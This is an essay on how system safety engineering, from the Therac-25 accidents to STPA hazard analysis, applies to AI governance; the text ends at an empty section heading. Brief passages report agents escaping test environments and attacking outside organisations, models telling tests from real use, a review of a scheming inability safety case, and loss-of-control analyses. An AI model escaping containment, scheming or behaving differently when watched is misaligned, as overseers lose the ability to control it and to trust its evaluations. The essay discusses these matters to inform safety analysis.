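# What system safety engineering recommends for AI governance, and how much of it has been adopted

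## System safety and how it reached AI governance

System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies, eliminates and controls hazards over a system's whole life. American aerospace engineers founded it in the 1950s to cope with the growing complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Civil aviation, the US Navy's submarine fleet and, more recently, radiation clinics have adopted versions of it. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has argued that system safety should also inform AI governance, which consists of the laws, standards and company policies that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence.

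Most of that group draw on Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist by training and a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson recalls that she had just joined a computer science faculty when a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her about a torpedo project and a problem he called "software safety". Several of her colleagues had already passed him on. She told him she knew nothing about the problem but would look into it, and she worked on it for the next thirty years.

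### Why software changed the problem

Machines made of switches, valves and relays fail mostly because parts break or wear out. Leveson (2017) explains in *The Therac-25* that engineers could test such a machine almost exhaustively and remove its design errors before use, leaving only random wear to cause failures in service. Reliability, the probability that a component does what its specification requires, was therefore a reasonable proxy for safety. This is no longer true with software, because a program is purely design, so it never wears out, and it has far too many possible states to test them all. Leveson adds that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, with the program doing what it was specified to do.

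The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six cancer patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner had no detailed information on how the manufacturer developed and managed its software, so they inferred most of that part of their account from letters and other sources.

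The Therac-25, made by the Canadian state-owned company AECL, could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam or convert the beam into X-rays for deeper ones. A turntable moved different hardware into the beam's path for each mode. The earlier Therac-20 had its own protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically keep the beam off when something is out of place. AECL chose not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In 1983 the company analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. AECL excluded any remaining programming errors from the analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It still assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to the event "Computer selects wrong energy", and did not justify the figure.

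On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then noticed the mistake and corrected it. She was experienced and quick, and she made the correction within the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. For most of that time, a flaw in the program kept it from registering edits, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which was not explained in the manual, and a dose far below the one she had requested. The machine had often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient in the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The second shot hit him as he was getting up to get help. He died five months later. Later simulations put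 the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed.

Three weeks later, the same thing happened to a second patient in Tyler, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault at will.

The bug that killed patients on the Therac-25 was also in the Therac-20, but there protective circuits kept the beam off and no patient was harmed. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, a physicist noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class arrived. He eventually worked out that beginners triggered the error by editing their entries in odd ways. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system around the software, not of the software itself.

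Correcting the flaws one at a time did not help either. In January 1987, a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was above zero, but the counter could not go past 255 and returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The eventual remedy included a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse and a separate sensor on the turntable, both of which worked independently of the program. A consultant to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, where the second accident happened, had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses. Thirty years later, Leveson found that engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear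 plants.

### Loss, hazard and constraint

An automatic garage door is a small enough system to show the discipline's vocabulary at work.

A **loss** is an outcome that those concerned agree they must prevent, and an accident is an event that causes one. For the garage door, the obvious loss is an injured child. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) defines safety as freedom from the losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Somebody therefore has to choose which losses to include. A household might add a crushed bicycle. For a computer system that helps run a welfare office, the losses could include the wrongful denial of benefits.

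A **hazard** is a state of the system that leads to a loss when combined with the worst conditions in its surroundings. Here it is a door that keeps coming down whatever is beneath it. On most days nothing is there and no harm follows, but the hazard still exists, because a child could run in after a ball. The definition is limited to states of the system because the designer can control the door but not the child.

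A **safety constraint** is a rule on behaviour or design that keeps the system out of a hazard. For example, the door must stop and reverse whenever it meets an obstacle. A sensor can enforce this rule, and so can a motor too weak to hurt anyone, which eliminates the hazard.

Safety is an **emergent property**, meaning that it arises from how a system's parts interact and nobody can assess it by examining one part alone. Suppose a garage door's remote control works from the street, its motor never stalls, and a light beam at knee height detects whatever crosses it. Each part meets its specification, but the door can still close on a toddler crawling below the beam when a parent presses the button from a car around the corner. A more reliable motor would make matters worse.

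The parent is as much a part of the system as the motor. A **sociotechnical system** is technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make, use and oversee it. For the garage door, these are the household, the installer, the manufacturer and whoever writes the standard for garage doors. The Dutch engineer Roel Dobbe applies the term to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which describes an AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions taken together.

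### The control loop

System safety treats preventing accidents as a control problem. A controller, human or automatic, acts on a process, observes the result and acts again. Following Leveson, Dobbe lists four conditions that a controller must meet.

The controller needs a *goal* that includes the safety constraints, in this case to close the garage door but never on anything. It needs the *power to act*, so the motor must be able to stop and reverse. It must be able to *observe* the process, which it does through the light beam. It also needs a *model* of what it controls, called a **process model**. For the garage door, this may be just a record of the door's position and a single bit for "clear" or "blocked". Any human in the loop also needs a model of both the door and the automation that moves it.

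Leveson finds that accidents often occur when the process model does not match the process. If the sensor jams at "clear", the controller, working as designed, will close the door on a bicycle. The field calls the resulting mistakes **unsafe control actions** and divides them into four types. The controller may command the door to close on someone, fail to command a reversal, command it too late, or hold an action for the wrong length of time, as when the door backs off an inch and stops.

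Only one of the four conditions, the power to act, was met at Tyler, since the Therac-25 could shut off its own beam. The goal was incomplete because the program appears to have had no check that the beam settings matched the turntable position. Observation failed because the intense beam saturated the chambers that measured the dose, and they read low. The models were also wrong. The program held settings for one mode and a turntable position for the other, and the operator's screen gave her every reason to think that her patient had received too low a dose.

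Control loops are also stacked. A standards body constrains the manufacturer of garage doors, the manufacturer instructs the installer, and the installer sets up the door, while complaints and accident reports travel back up. The **control structure** is this arrangement of people, organisations and machines, which enforces safety constraints through actions downward and feedback upward. Around the Therac-25, little feedback travelled upward. American rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices, and Congress didn't extend the duty to hospitals until 1990. According to Hager, AECL's staff told him after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no other overexposure, although the injury at Hamilton had led to a recall the year before.

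### Leveson's seven lessons

*Engineering a Safer World* opens with a critique of traditional safety engineering. Dobbe draws seven lessons from the book, restated below in plain words.

1. Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A system can cause harm while every part works, and can stay safe while some parts fail.
2. An accident is a process that involves the whole sociotechnical system. A chain of events leading back to one root cause cannot describe it adequately.
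3. Calculated probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk or to communicate it.
4. Operators' errors are a product of the environment in which they work. Anyone who wants fewer errors should change the environment.
5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe, and removing coding errors will do little for safety.
6. Systems tend to drift toward higher risk, as when a household tapes over the door's sensor because leaves keep tripping it. Such drift is predictable, so good design can prevent it, or warning signs can reveal it in time.
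7. Blame is the enemy of safety. Investigators should ask how the system as a whole contributed to the loss.

The Therac-25 illustrates most of these well. It fits the fifth less closely, because coding errors contributed to at least three of the overdoses. Leveson and Turner acknowledge this but call the case fairly unusual. They write that most computer-related accidents have involved requirements that omitted something or mishandled some condition in the surroundings. Even in this case, the bug could hurt people only because interlocks were missing.

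### From engineering to AI

The argument reached AI through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), by Dobbe and Raji, who had earlier published an audit of bias in AI systems with Buolamwini. The paper responds to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which Dobbe cites as typical of work that looks mainly at the objective, data and parameters inside the AI component. Raji and Dobbe reply that accidents have causes this view cannot explain. Their example is software that predicts crime. Developers may correct the model's outputs for bias, but officers still use their discretion and still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already over-police. Those arrest records then become training data for the next model. Raji and Dobbe also advise people to expect models to fail, and therefore to scrutinise the safeguards meant to catch those failures.

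Dobbe trained as a control engineer in Delft, earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley, and was among the first postdoctoral researchers at the AI Now Institute in New York. He now teaches at Delft University of Technology. His 2022 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* introduces system safety to newcomers from any discipline, especially policymakers, designers and managers. It pairs each of Leveson's lessons with an implication for AI and a strategy.

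| Leveson's lesson | Implication for AI | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reliability is not safety | Identify and eliminate hazards at the level of the system | Let hazards inform both the design and the control structure |
| 2. Event chains describe accidents poorly | Understand safety through sociotechnical constraints | Explain accidents by constraints, process models and control structures |
| 3. Probabilities give no guarantee of safety | State the conditions for safety explicitly | Describe the control loop: goal, action, observation, model |
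| 4. Operator error comes from the environment | Align the mental models of designers, operators and affected people | Give operators several paths to a safe state, control in small steps, and time to undo errors |
| 5. Reliable software may be unsafe | Include software, and the organisations it depends on, in the hazard analysis | System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's four-step method for finding hazards and the control failures behind them |
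| 6. Systems drift toward higher risk | Ensure safety during operation | Audits, investigations and reporting systems |
| 7. Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organisation open to learning | A "just culture", in which staff can report problems without fear and know how their employer will judge mistakes |

One of Dobbe's cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and used a risk classification system in the process. He examines the system against the four conditions of control. It had the power to act because it informed decisions about families. It drew on illegitimate inputs, did not model what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safeguards. He argues that if the system had modelled how a mistake affects a family's finances and health, its designers could have written a constraint to rule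 out unjustified accusations. Dobbe presents his strategies as a starting point and warns against expecting them to apply straightforwardly to AI.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a policy brief, appeared three years later, on 5 February 2025, five days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. In it, Dobbe responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts of the risks of general-purpose AI, and criticises the report's largely technical view of safety. He addresses industry, civil society and policymakers, especially in Europe, where the European Union was then drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI under its AI Act.

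The most recent of these works, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), is written for AI researchers and practitioners. Its title adapts that of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless driving. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. Joshua Kroll works at the Naval Postgraduate School, Andrew Smart at Google Research, R. Stuart Geiger at the University of California, San Diego, and Abigail Jacobs at the University of Michigan. They derive six organisational failures from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and see the same failures in the making of AI. They deny that AI is too novel for existing safety science. They also decline to treat AI as a disaster in itself, or to discuss the apocalyptic risks of hypothetical future systems,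 because they think such talk distracts from how risk arises in particular systems already in use.

This literature is small, and Dobbe wrote or co-wrote three of the four works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be. Kroll and colleagues broaden the literature's sources by relying not only on Leveson but also on sociologists of disaster such as Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger.

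Between them these authors put six recommendations to those who govern AI:

1. Treat safety as a property of the whole system in which a model operates.
2. Start the analysis from hazards instead of component reliability.
3. State safety as constraints that somebody must enforce, and be wary of failure probabilities. This bears on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
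4. Look to the design of work and organisations when operators err, and leave blame aside.
5. Keep checking systems in use through audits, incident reports and investigations.
6. Give a role to affected people, those on whom an AI system's behaviour falls, whether or not they use it.

How much of this regulators and AI developers have adopted is a separate question from whether the advice is sound.

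## Safety as a property of the whole system rather than the model

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. Developers usually test its safety by giving it prompts under controlled conditions and examining the answers. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides these tests by whether they measure what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters or deceives. Most of these tests don't account for who is using the model or why. According to the first of the six recommendations, no such test can establish safety, however good the score, because safety is a property of the whole system in which the model operates.

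### The argument from emergence

Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, as when a garage door closes on a crawling toddler. The cause must then lie in how the components interact with each other and with their surroundings. Safety is therefore an emergent property of the whole system, including when one of the components is an AI model.

Kroll and colleagues use "emergent" in a modest sense, to mean that people can describe a property briefly for the whole system but only clumsily for its parts. For example, "the door never closes on anyone" is a short requirement that covers a door, a sensor, a driver and a child together. To specify it for the motor alone, an engineer would have to list every situation in which the motor must not run.

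Dobbe uses two examples to show that a model's accuracy does not determine whether it is safe. Facial recognition is becoming more accurate, which makes it more harmful when used by people who want to marginalise a group. Aviation weather models are sometimes wrong, but their errors rarely endanger anyone because crews receive live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

A good safety record in one setting may also be weak evidence of safety in another. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing wanted to add a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and told regulators that its successful use on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Two fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for more than a year. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says participants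 agreed that safety depends on context, and it gives a much less serious example, in which a robot spills water. The spill matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

A model's good test scores therefore do not establish that the system is safe. The model's properties still matter, and Kroll and colleagues call good performance on such tests necessary for responsible design. A garage door motor too weak to hurt anyone is also an awkward case for the argument that safety is a property of the whole system, because the motor is safe in almost any doorway and an engineer can tell this by examining the motor alone.

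Even an argument that a model is unable to do something dangerous can depend on the system around the model. New capabilities can emerge from the surrounding software, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. For example, a language model may become more capable when somebody gives it a web browser. Google DeepMind made an inability argument about scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against the people who oversee it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no description of the system under assessment. It was unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and guardrails that might surround it. DeepMind wrote that the argument covered "internal deployment", but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight.

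### Predictive policing

Crime-prediction software, which Raji and Dobbe discussed in 2020 and Dobbe discussed again in his 2022 chapter, shows how a harm can continue after developers fix a model. The developers correct the predictions for bias, but the next model still learns from arrests that result from biased policing.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, and the corrected model sends half the patrols to each. But for the same conduct, officers make three arrests in North for every two in South. North then accounts for 60% of arrests, even though the model treated the districts alike. If later models allocate patrols in proportion to the previous round's arrests, North will get 60% of patrols in the next round and account for 69% of arrests, rising to 77% in the round after that.

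The developers could correct every new model back to an even split. This would stop North's share from growing, but it would remain at 60% because the officers' conduct has not changed. The corrected model would also appear to underestimate crime in North when its predictions were checked against arrest records.

Dobbe's remedy is to widen the system's boundary to include the places where the data come from and where officers use the tool. He recommends including conditions that the designers have some control over, because they can turn a hazard there into a requirement. Institutions have to take responsibility for the rest. In the policing example, the developers can refuse to treat arrests as a measure of crime, but only the department and those who oversee it can change how officers behave. A wide boundary therefore includes people the developers cannot direct, and the analysis will achieve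 little unless someone with authority over those people acts on it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Dobbe's 2025 critique of the first International AI Safety Report also centres on where to draw the system boundary. The report's glossary had no entry for "AI system", only one for "system", which it defined as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition covers only the technical part of an AI system and omits the user, so it offers no way to explain harms that arise from the interaction between a user and a model. In Dobbe's view, it also steers readers away from remedies such as training requirements, work protocols or outright bans.

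Dobbe has a similar complaint about the report's definition of safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". The definition also mentioned nefarious uses and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and he concedes that these point beyond the model. But he thinks the report as a whole confuses safety with reliability. One of its main conclusions was that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe behaviour by models. Dobbe treats this as a finding about the reliability of a component, and thinks the proper response is to ask whether the surrounding system can tolerate such behaviour. If it can't, he thinks people should reconsider using the model at all.

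The report did mention system safety at the start of its section on managing risk, and described it as covering organisational structures and human factors as well as hardware and software. Dobbe found this encouraging, but noted that the executive summary did not mention system safety.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared a year later and substantially changed one of the two definitions.

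| Subject | First edition (2025), as Dobbe quotes it | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| System | Models plus other components, such as interfaces or content filters | Models plus other components, such as a chat interface |
| Safety | Avoiding harmful outputs | Being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction |
| System safety | A definition, and a mention at the start of the section on managing risk | One of fourteen listed methods of analysing risk, and a glossary entry for STPA |

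The new definition of safety is based on harm instead of outputs, so Dobbe's most specific objection no longer applies. His objection to the word "system" still does, because the term still excludes the people who use and oversee AI. Bengio and colleagues also report evidence that supports his general view. In one study, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

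The second edition has moved further from Dobbe in its scope, however. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first edition covered. The injustice in the policing example therefore now falls outside the report, however one defines a system. Dobbe and Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, were among the second edition's many informal reviewers, but this does not establish whose comments led to the new wording.

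### The curse of flexibility

Dobbe ends his 2025 critique by claiming that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. He bases his argument on what he calls the "curse of flexibility", drawing on Leveson.

The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can add to a design, but software has no such physical limit. Developers can always add another function, and when something goes wrong they can add more code to deal with it. Deadlines and competition usually push them to do this rather than rework the design. The remaining limit is how much people can understand, and in Leveson's view the most serious problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or should not do.

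Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. Researchers still know little about how large models work internally, and developers deal with bad outputs by adding filters and further training to a model they take as given. Other companies then build products on the model, which further separates the people who program the system from those who know the hospital or welfare office where it will run. Dobbe's earlier opinion piece, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), made the point more strongly, calling frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, "unsafe-by-design".

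These conclusions combine two claims that need different support. The first is that nobody can judge a model's safety apart from its use, and the second is that frontier models are unsafe by design. A general-purpose model has no particular context, so if Dobbe is right about the first claim, calling such a model either safe or unsafe is incomplete. He therefore needs other grounds for the second claim.

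The other claim, that general-purpose models really are dangerous, depends on the curse of flexibility and has some evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantitative safety thresholds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that aircraft software stays fixed after certification. When a developer builds on another company's language model, however, the supplier may update the model, so that the developer is no longer running the system it assessed.

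A system can still be safe when nobody fully understands one of its components. The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25 but hurt nobody, because its protective circuits worked independently of the program. Designers can do something similar with a model they don't fully understand if they know which errors would matter and have an independent way to stop them. This is harder for a general model that acts on its own across many tasks than for a model with one narrow job.

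Dobbe's considered position is milder than his slogan. He answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, and advises that simpler models, or other solutions that engineers can analyse, may make more sense in many safety-critical settings. The evidence supports that advice, but it does not show that a system containing a general-purpose model cannot be safe.

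### The argument from misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, reached a similar view in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, whereas system safety grew out of the study of accidents. Its argument depends on what information a model has.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious content is on the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to be sure that a model will not write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails. They find the same pattern in disinformation, since a propagandist can ask a model for accurate news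 summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They infer that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, at the points where attackers use its outputs. Against phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

They allow exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they think a model should refuse to produce it. They also expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures that do not involve misuse, and they see some value in training models to refuse harmful requests. Their position is closer than the titles suggest to that of Cullen (2024), who replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either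 are unhelpful.

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor played down the fear that language models would help bioterrorists, arguing that the information was already online and that the hard parts were other steps, such as growing a pathogen in a laboratory. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This weakens the assumption that a model adds little to what an attacker can already find, though it does not affect the logic of the phishing example.

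### The case for safety at the level of the model

The first argument for treating safety as a property of the model is that a model keeps its dangerous capabilities wherever it is deployed. A model that can find and exploit security holes can do so whether it runs in a tutoring app or at a security firm. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Even models developed separately by different companies may share weaknesses. A developer can correct such a fault once at the source, whereas thousands of downstream companies would each have to notice it. Governments restrict the sale of explosives for a similar reason, since the material is dangerous whatever the buyer intends.

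The case is stronger still when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model, alter it, strip out its safeguards and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install an update. There is no longer a single context to assess, and no one is in charge of all the contexts. The only safety measures that go out with every copy are those the developer applied to the model before release, and some last better than others. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

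AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites, are also hard to assess in context because a capable agent may not stay in the setting where it was assessed. In 2026, several agents left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. Observing an agent in its assigned setting may also mislead, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In these cases, what a model can do and what it tends to do unobserved matter more than its assigned task. Korzekwa (2023) made a related criticism in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, arguing that many policy proposals ignored the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

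System safety has an answer to the first of these points, since its methods have never exempted components from scrutiny. Dobbe wants designers to set safety requirements for the whole system and then derive requirements for each part, which could well include a limit on what a model may know or do. But he denies that meeting such a limit amounts to safety. A capability also differs from a hazard, which is a state of the whole system. For example, the hazard might be that a model can exploit security holes, is connected to the internet and has nobody able to stop it in time. Designers can change any of those conditions. Kroll and colleagues add that a large model looks like a single component but actually combines many components, inputs and human decisions.

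The case for treating safety as a property of the whole system is weaker for models with open weights. In control-loop terms, a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of the ability to observe the model and act on it. The release is therefore the last decision that can cover every copy, and a careful analyst would have to assume the worst about what happens afterwards. *When Openness Fails* (2025), which applies Leveson's lessons to open AI systems, recommends judging a system's openness by its intended audience and environment. That works for a known group of users, but not for a model that anyone can download. An analysis that has to allow for every possible user becomes largely an analysis of what the model can do.

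Even then, the defences that society already has remain part of the context. Narayanan and Kapoor helped develop a way to estimate how much risk a model's release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk from automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk from sexual images of people who had not consented. Capabilities have grown since, so the first judgement may no longer hold, but the comparison still requires facts about the world as well as the model.

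For agents, the reply is that the assigned setting was only an assumption by the designers. The system to analyse includes the sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain the agent), the passwords the agent can access and the staff who monitor it. An agent can escape only if it is capable enough and the barriers have a gap. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how capable the agent is, which requires the model tests that system safety considers insufficient. Cullen's position therefore holds up better than either extreme. Tests and limits on models are indispensable where a model's users are unknown or its own actions may take it outside its assigned setting, but they cannot show that any particular use is safe.

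### A split over loss of control

People who use system safety disagree about whether some of these dangers deserve attention. Kroll and colleagues reject questions of risk "from AI", and Dobbe's 2023 opinion piece similarly compared scenarios of superintelligent AI to science fiction. Others have applied Leveson's methods to the most capable models, as in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) apply them to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The latter shares Kroll and colleagues' premise that a loss can occur while every component is working properly.

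System safety analysis cannot settle this disagreement, which is about priorities. An analysis begins with the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, and these can include loss of control. Kroll and colleagues dispute whether that loss should compete for attention with harms that people already suffer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate entries for system safety assessment and loss-of-control risk assessment in its chapter on assessing risk, and the system safety entry takes up less than a page.

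## Starting from hazards instead of component reliability

The second of the six recommendations is to start from hazards. A hospital considering an AI tool would first identify the conditions in the hospital that could lead to a patient's death once the tool is in use, and what prevents them. That analysis then determines how reliable the tool needs to be. Hospitals usually start instead by asking the supplier how often the tool is right.

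Dobbe bases this advice on Leveson's first lesson, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The example below uses numbers from a hypothetical hospital to illustrate both parts of that claim.

### Two triage tools

The invented hospital's emergency department receives 2,000 urgent patients a year, along with many others who can safely wait. A triage tool reads each new patient's symptoms and vital signs and assigns them to an urgent or a routine queue. One supplier's tool catches 95% of the urgent patients, so it misses 100 a year. A rival's tool catches 98% and misses 40.

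The hospital buys the weaker tool, but its nurses recheck every patient the tool sends to the routine queue and catch 90% of the misses. That leaves 10 urgent patients a year in the wrong queue. A second hospital of the same size buys the better tool and skips the recheck, which leaves 40. The first hospital is safer despite its less reliable tool, so a highly reliable tool is not necessary for safety. To match the first hospital without a recheck, a tool would have to catch 99.5% of urgent patients.

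If everything else stayed the same, the better tool combined with the recheck would leave only four urgent patients in the wrong queue, and nobody would choose the weaker one. Dobbe accepts that reliability and safety are related, but a better tool can also change how people work. Suppose the tool sends 16,000 patients a year to the routine queue. With the weaker tool, one in every 160 patients the nurses recheck is a missed urgent case. With the better one, it is one in 400, and people who almost never find anything tend to look less hard. If the nurses' catch rate falls below 75%, the hospital with the better tool will leave more than 10 urgent patients in the wrong queue, which is more than it would have left with the weaker tool.

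High reliability is not sufficient for safety either. Suppose a triage tool always correctly judges a patient's condition on arrival. A man comes in with mild stomach pain, the tool rightly sends him to the routine queue, and his appendix bursts two hours later while he waits. The tool met its specification, but the department was unsafe because nobody had the job of checking on him again.

The example also shows that safety can depend on reliability, since the first hospital is safe only if the nurses' 90% figure is about right. That figure may be wrong. If the nurses see the tool's score before they see the patient, they may repeat its mistakes, and then the recheck will fail for the patients who need it. The recheck has to be independent of the tool, as the Therac-20's protective circuits were independent of its program. Engineers still need to know how reliable the parts are, but they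 have to study the system first to find out which failures matter.

### The older approach

Many older safety engineering methods start with a system's parts. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, a team lists the functions of a component or the steps of a process and works out how each could go wrong. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it is likely to occur and how well existing controls would detect it. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number", which it uses to decide which failures to deal with first.

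For the triage tool, the failure "sends an urgent patient to the routine queue" might score 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection, giving a product of 108. Failures that are harder to notice conventionally get higher detection scores. The table does not include the case of the man with appendicitis, because the tool did not fail.

A careful team could still find his case with FMEA, which can examine a process as well as a component. If the team lists "a nurse watches the routine queue" as a step, it can identify "the nurse does not look again" as a way for that step to fail. But the team can only examine the steps it has listed, and nobody in this department had thought of that step.

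### The four steps of STPA

STPA starts from the outcomes people want to prevent and works back to the ways they could come about. Leveson and John Thomas described it in a 2018 handbook. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it for AI and provides a guideline with instructions for each step.

The analysts begin by listing the losses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend four to six, and no more than ten. They expect the list to include poor performance and social harms, such as injustice or a loss of privacy, as well as death and injury. The invented hospital might list four: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late, staff lose time, one group of patients waits longer than others with the same condition, and medical records leak. The analysts then draw the system's boundary around what somebody involved can control. Here that includes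 the tool, its supplier, the nurses and the managers, but not the number of people who fall ill on a given night.

Within that boundary they look for hazards. Three will do for the example:

- **H1.** An urgent patient is in the routine queue for longer than their condition allows.
- **H2.** The urgent queue is so full that urgent patients wait too long in it.
- **H3.** The hospital is using a version of the tool whose error rate on its own patients nobody knows.

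None of these mentions a failure. H1 covers the patient whom the tool missed and also the man who got worse while he waited.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, with control actions as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. The supplier updates the tool. Managers set the score above which a patient counts as urgent and decide how many nurses are on duty. The tool assigns patients to queues, and the nurses can move them. This hospital has few upward arrows. Only the wards find out that a patient from the routine queue was seriously ill, and no arrow runs from the wards back to the triage desk, so the people who run triage never learn about patients whom both the tool and the nurses missed.

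Drawing the diagram also requires analysts to decide whether the tool controls its users or they control it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that an AI component's place in the hierarchy is not fixed. Staff control a tool when they are free to ignore its advice, but if their employer requires them to follow it, the tool in effect controls them, even if it is marketed as decision support.

In the third step, the analysts check each control action against the four types of unsafe control action. The table shows this check for one action, in which a nurse rechecks the routine queue and moves any urgent patients out of it.

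| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No nurse rechecks a patient whom the tool sent to the routine queue | H1 |
| Harmful when given | A cautious nurse moves so many mild cases to the urgent queue that serious ones wait there | H2 |
| Mistimed | The nurse reaches an urgent patient only after three hours | H1 |
| Too long or too brief | The nurse checks once and does not come back as the patient gets worse | H1 |

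The final step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a sensible person or a working machine might do any of these things. In one scenario for the missing recheck, the supplier releases an update that raises the tool's catch rate from 95% to 98%. A manager reads the figure, decides that rechecking is no longer worth a nurse's time and closes the post. The manager's process model includes the tool's accuracy but leaves out the 90 patients a year whom the nurses had been catching. Nothing corrects the model, because the wards' findings do not reach the manager. The tool has become more reliable, but the number of urgent patients left in the wrong queue has risen from 10 to 40 a year.

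### From hazard to requirement

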